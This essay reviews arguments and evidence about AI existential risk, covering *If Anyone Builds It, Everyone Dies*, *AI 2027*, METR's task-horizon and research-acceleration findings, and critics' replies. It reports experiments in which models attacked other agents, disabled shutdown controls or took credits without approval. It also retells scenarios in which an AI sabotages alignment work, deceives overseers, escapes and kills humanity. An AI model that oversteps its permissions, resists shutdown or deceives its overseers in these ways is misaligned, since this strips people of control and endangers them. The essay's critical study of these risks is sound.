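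*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of AI agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent to take its energy in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked five times in the first condition and once in the second. Four other models never attacked. It is unclear from these results whether GPT-4o treated survival as a means to some further goal or was continuing a familiar kind of story about desperate people.

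In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove these problems. They gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or saving a training run before a cost-control system shut it down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned, such as moving credits from another team without approval or disabling the shutdown controls. Each task came in eight versions, and every model did every version three times, for 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the computer to see what the model had done.

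Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Google models accounted for 57 of these, each taking it in about 17% of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded, never took it. The rate also varied between versions of the task.

| Change to the task | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The official route no longer works | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
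| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The prompt calls success critical | 0.0 |
| The prompt adds an existential threat to the critical stakes | −0.5 |
| The permitted shortcut no longer helps with the task | −7.6 |

The last row is the best evidence for instrumental behaviour. With permission held fixed, models used the shortcut less when it gained them nothing. Dramatic language had no such effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of strategic planning against users. In 74 of the 83 cases where the records supported the computer's verdict, the model had tried the official route first. In one case, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, took them from another team and noted that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

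A true maximiser, unlike GPT-5.5, would take any shortcut that raised its chance of success, whatever the rules, unless breaking them threatened its goal. When the official route was blocked, the ten models used the shortcut in only 37 of 210 runs, although some may have failed to find it rather than declined it. In a smaller follow-up with the two Google models, a reminder of the policy cut its use from 13 of 18 runs to 4. Most of these systems look more like Thorstad at the bank than like the paperclip machine. They reason about means and ends, they have other concerns, and some of them give way more easily than others. Their goal also comes from the prompt and usually ends with the task.

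The results also do not confirm convergence in Bostrom's sense, which would require the same means to appear across many different final goals. Some of the shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for a later session, are only loosely related to his list.

Training could make models more like the maximiser. A revised version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximise the reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. Developers apply a similar pressure when they reward agents for finishing long tasks, but they also train them to respect rules. The balance between the two may help explain why the Google models took shortcuts so much more often than the rest, but an experiment that compares finished models can't separate its effect from those of the many other differences in how companies train them.

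## The argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The paperclip maximiser shows what might happen if a superintelligence had an aim that left no place for people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, argues that something like this will happen if anyone builds a superintelligence soon. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that people would, by default, lose control of a superhuman system.

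Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean the title literally, but only for a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and something like the present understanding of AI. Jakub Kraus quotes this condition in his December 2025 review of the book for Lawfare. The book does not claim that every possible superintelligence would kill people.

### The premises

The argument has four main steps.

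1. **Developers grow AI, they don't design it.** Nobody writes the AI's aims, and nobody can reliably read them off the billions of numbers that training produces.
2. **Training produces aims that nobody chose.** It selects for behaviour, and many different aims can lead to the same behaviour during training.
3. **A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.**
4. **Its aims would leave no room for humans.** People are not the most efficient means to almost any end, so an AI that doesn't value them for their own sake has no lasting reason to keep them.

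The conclusion also depends on people being unable to correct a first failure. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, counts three explicit premises and two implicit ones, and finds that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". The reviewer agrees with about half of the book.

The claim that developers grow AI is a standard description of how companies make language models. To support the claim that AI would win a conflict with humanity, Yudkowsky has long cited AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he takes this to show that human ability is not an upper limit for AI, which seems right. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play an enormous number of games in a day. An AI that planned to defeat humanity would have to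 succeed without rehearsing the whole plan, and it would need physical means that reached everyone.

### What evolution shows about training

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly by analogy with evolution that an AI would have aims its developers did not choose. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, yet the people it produced want food, sex, status and love, and many of them use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that developers reward for good behaviour would similarly acquire aims that merely coincided with good behaviour during training. Once the AI had new options, pursuing those aims would no longer produce good behaviour.

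One objection is that many people do want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that sperm banks pay their donors, whereas men who cared about spreading their genes would pay the banks. They also imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness. They expect parents would eventually want it for their children, which would mean people care about having children but not about passing on genes.

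*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that evolution is the wrong comparison for gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's numbers in training. Nobody chose the environment in which humans evolved, but developers choose what a model reads and which behaviour they reward. This is more like breeding dogs from wolves, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Training is also more precise than breeding, because it adjusts the model directly instead of waiting for a useful mutation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, thinks careful people could breed an animal for intelligence and friendliness together, and that the friendliness would plausibly hold until the animals were far more capable than humans.

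The essay on breeding admits that a dog's good nature might not be enough, since a superintelligent dog could love its owner and still replace humanity with better owners. Breeders know how dogs behave in homes and fields, but they have no experience with dogs that can redesign the world. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the same gap, so switching to the breeding analogy makes their conclusion less likely but doesn't remove the reason for it.

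*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* replies that the details of evolution don't matter much, because any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into complications, including some with no parallel in biology. This protects the argument from objections about dogs, but it also removes some of the argument's support, because evolution was its best example of how large the complications could be.

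Evidence from AI systems is more useful than either analogy. The agent that ran to the coin's old position shows that training can instil the wrong aim. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes a later result from the AI company Anthropic, in which models graded transcripts. When told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When told that a positive grade would lead to punishment, they gave the same transcripts positive grades only 3% of the time. The reviewer takes this as a sign that models act on consequences, though not yet as proof that they have goals. Nobody appears to have asked the models to protect the authors, so the result fits the claim that training produces aims nobody chose. It also counts against the claim that such aims would leave no room for people, since the aim here seems to be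 sparing others from punishment.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that an AI that has learned to seem friendly is probably not friendly underneath, just as a predictor of birds does not become a bird. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a program that predicts birds can't fly, but a model that predicts what a kind person would do next does help someone if its tools carry out the prediction. However, a superintelligence would face many situations unlike any in the training text, where there is no kind person's behaviour to predict.

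### Sable

The middle part of the book tells an extinction story, which Yudkowsky and Soares present as one possible scenario, not a forecast. In it, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's training on games, deception challenges and hard problems strengthens its tendency to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently. Sable works out that it could accomplish more without its constraints and escapes.

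Sable then gathers money and human helpers while hardly anyone knows it exists. It causes a deadly plague, and the survivors give it more and more computers and robots because they need its help to treat the sick and replace lost workers. Once its own industry can run without people, it makes itself far more intelligent and transforms the planet, which kills whoever is left.

Sable keeps enough people alive until it can replace them, unlike Čapek's robots, which killed the people they depended on and realized their mistake too late. Sable never hates anyone. It spreads the plague on purpose to gain power, but the last deaths are a by-product of its industry.

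### Three reasons to kill everyone

Soares (2023) had set out the reasons two years earlier in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which asks what an AI truly indifferent to people would do and gives three answers.

People might die as a side effect of the AI's actions, which is indifferent elimination in the strict sense. For example, if the AI surrounded the sun with energy collectors, the earth would freeze, whether or not the AI had any use for it.

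The AI might also use living things on earth for energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. He answers the objection that space holds far more energy by saying that the AI can take both, as long as harvesting life on earth yields more energy than it uses. Burning the forests and crops would starve people as a side effect, while killing people to use their bodies for energy would be instrumental.

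Finally, people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the first to kill them than to watch them all forever. This killing would also be instrumental, and of the three reasons, only this one makes humans a target because of what they might do.

None of the reasons involves hostility. All of them follow from instrumental convergence.

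### Whether an AI would leave survivors

Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. He means this as a warning, but it also supports his opponents' case, because horses did not die out and mild affection from some people was enough to save them.

Christiano made a similar argument in a reply to Soares's post. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. Like Greenblatt, he concluded that even a tiny preference about people would outweigh such a small gain. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but put the probability nearer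 50% than 99%.

The argument compares two quantities. Let c be the share of its eventual resources that an AI would lose by sparing people. Let w be the value it places on their survival, as a share of the value of everything it could achieve with all those resources. It spares them if

w > c

With c at a billionth, w can be very small, but a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy. An AI that valued every further galaxy as much as the last, like the paperclip maximiser, would spare people only if it preferred their survival to a galaxy full of whatever it wanted. Most people would call that more than caring slightly. The argument is much stronger if the AI's other wants become less pressing as it satisfies them. Christiano expects something like this because he suspects that most minds have messy preferences and few maximise one simple quantity.

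Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, lists three ways in which a weak wish to spare people might not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a serious loss. Several AI systems might be in an industrial race in which none could slow down without falling behind. Or the AI might never act on the wish, as human organisations tend to neglect very small priorities. He gives these exceptions about a 20% chance, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that a weak motive exists and suffices. He adds that an AI with such a motive might still boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

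Christiano considers conflict among AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A few days' lead could decide which AI gets most of the resources, even though it means little to a civilisation as a whole. Soares replied that he didn't expect such conflicts to last long, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

That reply creates a difficulty for the book. The more completely one AI dominates, the more certain it is to win a war against humanity, but the less practical reason it has to kill everyone, because it has less to fear from people and loses less by sparing them. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humans almost harmless using well under a trillionth of its resources. The prediction that everyone dies would then depend almost entirely on the AI not caring about people at all.

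In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way for people to fare well. Suppose it had a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Or it might preserve humans but edit them to suit its taste, as people who love nature might edit out parasites that eat their hosts alive.

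Some of these futures involve extinction, but others do not. Edited or captive humans would still be alive, though permanently disempowered, perhaps dreadfully so. The argument about the right way to care is a good reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would give people a happy future, but a much weaker reason to believe the title's claim that everyone would die. When a commenter raised this in 2023, Soares replied that every plausible future he saw for humanity after such a takeover involved something he would count as death, and that he thought people were unlikely to be left confined to the solar system with primitive technology. He acknowledged that he hadn't thought much about the question, because he was mainly concerned with the rest of the universe.

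Greenblatt agrees that the answer should change little about what people do now, since a takeover would be terrible either way. But neither side has much evidence about whether a takeover would lead to extinction. Christiano, Greenblatt, Yudkowsky and Soares are all guessing at the preferences of minds that don't exist, and their guesses justify confidence well short of certainty.

### One try

Engineers usually make mistakes and then correct them. Yudkowsky expects AI to be different because, he argues in *AGI Ruin*, failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe launched in 1992. Contact ended after 330 days of flight, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit, and nobody could reach it to repair it. The best guess is that a valve had leaked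 fuel and oxidiser vapours during the journey, and that they exploded when the engine restarted.

Engineers could learn from that loss before launching another probe. After a successful AI takeover, by definition, people could not try again. The disagreement is about how much they could learn beforehand. A commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes Christiano as saying that Yudkowsky often confuses having to get alignment right on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything from earlier experiments and failures. Anthropic has a plan that relies on such learning. Its researchers would look for warning signs, return to an earlier stage of training when they found any, and repeat this until the signs stopped. They would keep monitoring the system after release.

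The plan works only if the warning signs appear in time. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that developers can test models in a wide range of environments, but a commenter on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that they can't test the environments that matter, because nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to seize the world and see what it does. But one of Soares's readers pointed out that a weaker AI might try first and fail, which would be a very clear warning. Such a warning is more likely if AI improves gradually than if it goes from manageable to overwhelming within months. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, though he takes the possibility of much larger jumps seriously.

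MacAskill puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10%, and says that others who share his general outlook go as high as 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that present alignment work is useful but insufficient, and MacAskill questions their confidence that no amount of it would be enough, even with extra time and help from AI. Some arithmetic supports him. If the four premises and the assumption about a single try were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion would have a 59% chance. For the conclusion to reach 95%, each would need about 99%. The premises are not really independent, but the evidence for most of them is not nearly strong enough to justify 99%.

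The book's certainty is partly strategic. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to an unambiguous one, though the review also says MIRI sincerely holds the view. Even an admiring *Book Review* on another site adds "probably" before "dies".

### El Louadi's objection that nobody has seen any of it

Some critics reject the whole approach. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book a chain of thought experiments and unexamined premises. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi tries to support a similar verdict with data. He says the standard argument requires sustained self-improvement by AI, strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that developers can't fix. He finds that nobody has observed any of these in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the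 idea of an intelligence explosion.

His evidence on self-improvement was weak even then. His main graph shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. He calculated that line from the growth in computing power, using a known formula, rather than from measured performance, so it would have been smooth whatever AI systems were doing. He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Gains on an exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%, so this is poor evidence of diminishing returns.

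Developments in 2026 have made other parts of the critique outdated. El Louadi called current models "narrow" and said that people had originated every major advance in AI. Models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics. AI now contributes to its own improvement, but people still direct and supervise the work, so this is not yet the runaway process that Good imagined.

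The claim about strategic awareness also needs revising. The models in the grading test changed their verdicts according to who would suffer, and in the *Instrumental Choices* experiments some models took unauthorised shortcuts when these helped with the task. Neither result shows a plan against humanity. El Louadi remarks that flattery by chatbots shows too much deference, and so contradicts the fear of a cold, scheming machine. But El Louadi overlooks that Yudkowsky and Soares would see the flattery as a mild example of an aim that nobody chose, since developers wanted helpful answers and got a tendency to please.

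El Louadi's strongest point, that nobody has observed lethal misalignment that resists correction, still stands, and he is right that predictions of near-certain death need better support than they have. The long absence of such evidence should lower the estimates of near-term catastrophe made by people who expected to see it by now. He thinks it should lower everyone's, but it has less force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the fatal behaviour only from systems much more capable than any in his data. He also concedes that the record to 2025 doesn't rule out later acceleration.

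He also ranks risks by whether anyone has documented them, placing job losses, bias and the concentration of power above superintelligence, and he wants governments to deal with the documented ones first. That is reasonable advice about harms that are already happening, but the ranking is an incomplete measure of danger, since it would also place full-scale nuclear war, which has never happened, below the documented harms.

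## AI 2027, an extinction story with dates

Yudkowsky and Soares gave no dates for Sable, so nobody can check the timing of their story. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) told a similar story month by month and invited readers to check it against events. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is an accomplished forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a narrative. They published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

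### One vote, two endings

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model, and both governments start to treat AI as an arms race. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September the next model, Agent-4, does a year's worth of algorithm research every week.

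Agent-4 is misaligned. Its developers mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and could check honesty only in a few narrow areas, so it ends up pursuing research progress and influence, and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. Staff notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging that work. Someone leaks their memo about this to the press. A committee of company managers and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with the Chinese project two months behind.

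In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims. The successor wins trust by giving excellent advice, and the United States and China hand their weapons to AI systems and fill special economic zones with robot factories. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange a peace under which a joint system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned systems that designed it, though people think it will serve both nations.

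In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link between copies of Agent-4, brings in outside experts and questions each copy separately. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts them down. OpenBrain then builds a weaker model that reasons in plain English, so that people can read its plans, and develops stronger models from there. Humans stay in charge, but only a small group of them. In a Lawfare interview about *AI 2027*, one of its writers said that control passes to the oversight committee, a mix of chief executives and government officials that includes the president.

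### Why Consensus-1 kills

In the race ending of AI 2027, robot factories fill their zones and much of the ocean, and Consensus-1 then builds around people for about three months. In mid-2030 it finds them "too much of an impediment", kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors.

The attack is deliberate elimination, because it would fail in its purpose if people survived. It is also instrumental, since Consensus-1 kills people to get the land they live on, not out of hatred. The pollution and lost farmland of the previous three months would count as indifferent harm.

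However, Consensus-1 has little motive to kill everyone. By 2030 it has captured the governments, can easily get permission to build in human areas, and faces a population that mostly wouldn't resist. Killing everyone gains it some land a little sooner. On Greenblatt's and Christiano's reasoning, even a faint preference for human survival would have prevented the killing, so the scenario has to assume there is none. It accordingly describes Agent-4 as caring about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. Yet Consensus-1 also keeps scans of its victims' brains "for future study or revival", and later breeds human-like creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. This is extinction in the strict sense, but a system with that much interest in people might as easily have kept a reserve of real ones. *AI 2027* covers the decision to kill in a couple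 of sentences, although it has long supplements on when AI will automate research.

### From task lengths to superintelligence

The forecast starts from a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon". METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 50% of the time. The model itself may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

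The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. It was roughly one hour in March 2025. Six more doublings would bring it to 64 hours by March 2027, but *AI 2027* suggests that by then AI could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or eleven doublings from one hour. At four months each, the horizon would not reach that length until late 2028, and reaching it at the higher 80% success rate would take longer.

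So the forecast needs the doublings themselves to get faster. One version of the model makes each doubling take 10% less time than the last. If the first takes four months, the total time for all of them is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

and the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. A critic who writes as titotal objected in June 2025 that such a curve shoots up within a few years almost wherever it starts, so the data hardly matter. There is some sense behind the curve, since someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one. But the argument doesn't say when the bend should come, and the date depends on that.

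The second half of the forecast covers the months after AI takes over the coding. For each milestone, the team estimated how long people alone would need to reach it, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. At fifty times the speed, research that would take people ten years takes about ten weeks. In the scenario, this speedup lets OpenBrain go from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December.

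This is an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to I. J. Good in 1965. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines than people can, and that those machines could design still better ones. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that fails in the story *AI 2027* tells.

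Whether AI progress runs away depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up research and how much more work the next generation takes to build. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research, and the first takes a year to build. If every later generation needs the same amount of work, they arrive after another six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole series fits inside two years. If the work doubles each time, each generation still takes a year. If it triples, the gaps grow to 18 months and then 27, so progress slows down even though research keeps getting faster.

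The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that good ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks would hold back an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility of an explosion seriously but list his paper among the strongest cases against one. *AI 2027* partly accounts for these objections. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a person, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold because they must wait for computers to run their experiments. It also accepts that a hundredfold speed-up would soon reach the limits that ordinary research would have reached in five or ten years.

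### Dates that move

The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely single year for superintelligence to arrive, but most members had later median estimates. Many readers took the title as a prediction that it would arrive that year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, gave the early dates less weight than the main team did.

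The dates have since moved in both directions.

| When they forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027 in the story; Lifland's own median was 2030 |
| July 2025 | Median about a year and a half later than before |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
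| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, probably during 2027 (all of them) |

They also admitted that a graph they had shared widely showed a curve their model had not produced, and they replaced it in December 2025.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave newer METR data as one reason for moving their forecast to 2028. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, now thought full automation required a time horizon of one year at 80% reliability, down from three. This change was a judgement, perhaps a good one, and it shifts the forecast a lot. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree strongly about how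 far the curve should bend. The update also added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, writing that AI had already sped up overall progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its past rate. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this happening by that date had been less than 4%. They now put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%, and they call for a pause.

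The forecast moved from 2027 to about 2030 and back in twenty months, which shows that the data only loosely constrain it. The team deserves credit for publishing every revision, including those that made the title look wrong. Anyone planning around the latest date should expect it to change again.

### The record to December 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their team's early predictions and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The best score on a standard test of fixing software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the 85% they had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a full year) reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion they expected. Most of the descriptive claims also held up, such as the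 prediction that agents would work like junior employees and make funny mistakes.

METR's latest figures, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Five doublings from one hour would have given 32 hours, so the trend of doubling every four months has held up well, allowing for the change of tasks. But another four months at this rate gives only about 60 hours by March 2027, at 50% reliability. The suggestion that AI would by then handle tasks lasting years looks badly wrong, unless the companies' unreleased models are very far ahead.

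The story looks much better on AI's share of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain, but the ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice did as well as the human researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

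More code doesn't bring an equal gain in research. A commenter on a post about this by Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out that if half the work is something other than coding, and coding can't substitute for it, even infinitely fast coding can only double the output.

METR tried to measure the overall effect directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7 from this, and they reckon it puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks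 are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *AI 2027*, too, "research taste", the knack of choosing what to study, is the last thing the models learn, but they learn it within months.

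### Speed is not the ending

All of this evidence is about how fast AI improves, and none of it shows that a fast-improving AI would turn against people, hide this from its overseers, gain control of armies and factories, and then kill everyone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the two questions separately. It said the models of July 2026 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from them was low.

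Speed does matter indirectly, because a fast intelligence explosion would weaken the human response. If a year of progress takes a month, safety staff have a twelfth of the time to notice and fix a problem, and a two-month lead over a rival becomes very hard to give up. But speed wouldn't give an AI a harmful aim, and it isn't evidence about whether anyone would survive.

The AI's harmful aim in *AI 2027* depends heavily on a technical guess that by April 2027 models will stop reasoning in words and start passing themselves long strings of numbers that people can't read. The scenario's team admits that if the first AI systems to automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be "much easier to notice" and the story becomes considerably more hopeful. The race with China is another assumption. Rendall and colleagues agree that a race could cause humanity to lose control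 of AI, but they think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The *AI 2027* team doesn't treat the race as inevitable either. In July 2026 it recommended that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a story makes it feel more likely, even though it makes the story less likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking some professional forecasters for the probability of a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, for any reason. They asked others for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a higher probability, which can't be right, because an invasion followed by a break is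 only one of the ways a break could happen. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easy to picture.

*AI 2027* supplies causes all the way through. Reduce the race ending to five steps: AI automates AI research, this leads quickly to superintelligence, the result is hostile to its makers' control, the people in charge keep using it despite the warnings, and it kills everyone when it could have spared them. Give each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. A reader would nod at every one of them. The chance of all five is

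0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. Add a sixth step with even odds, say that it all happens by 2030, and the figure falls to 16%. The stolen model, the 6–4 vote and the fake treaty would each lower it further.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that it is worth working through a specific case even if that case is unlikely. He's right, and extinction is more likely than this one story, because other routes can lead to it without a Chinese theft or a treaty. But the story's ending isn't probable just because none of its steps is absurd.

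### The rival forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a very different forecast in the same month as *AI 2027*. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They argue that the last step is slow and that faster invention does little to speed it up. They also doubt that anyone would give an AI control of something important before it had proved reliable on less important tasks, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

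*AI 2027* has an answer to the first point. An AI company doesn't need to wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt AI if its models are improving its own models, and this early part of the story takes place almost entirely inside one company. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the answer has some force. The later part is more open to the objection, because Consensus-1 can't kill anyone without factories, robots and military access, and the scenario gets these by having governments waive the rules and investors put up trillions of dollars, all within about two years. The two forecasts also disagree sharply about trust. Agent-5 does prove itself on smaller jobs first, but it does so deliberately. A good record, which is strong evidence about an ordinary machine, is much weaker evidence about one that knows people are keeping the record.

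Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously that AI may automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They point to a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. METR's results on judgement support this. If the chasm persists, research taste stays scarce and the intelligence explosion stalls at its first stage. If it closes during 2027, the *AI 2027* team will have been right about speed, and the debate will move to whether human institutions still set the pace.

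## Humans crowded out by an economy of machines

In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 decides to kill people because they are in its way. In another group of scenarios, no person or machine makes such a decision. Companies and governments replace people with AI for ordinary reasons, and people lose their jobs, then their influence, and finally their access to food. Unlike the paperclip maximiser scenario, this kind of indifferent elimination doesn't require a single powerful AI with a dangerous goal.

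### A story in which nobody plans a killing

Critch and Tsimerman wrote one such story for the unintentional branch of their decision tree. It starts in 2026, when language models handle business correspondence so patiently that customers who reach a human ask for a machine. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to see theirs as friends. People then debate whether robots are sentient, and more and more countries give some of them legal rights. Politicians come close to promising that they will do whatever their AI advisers recommend, and measurable parts of the economy improve. In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons and pledge their earnings to charity. They soon do almost all paid work, buy most of what the economy produces and outnumber human voters.

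Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short, and in some regions pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect machines. People protest, but without money or votes they can't pressure anyone. Some turn to violence, and the machines quickly kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects.

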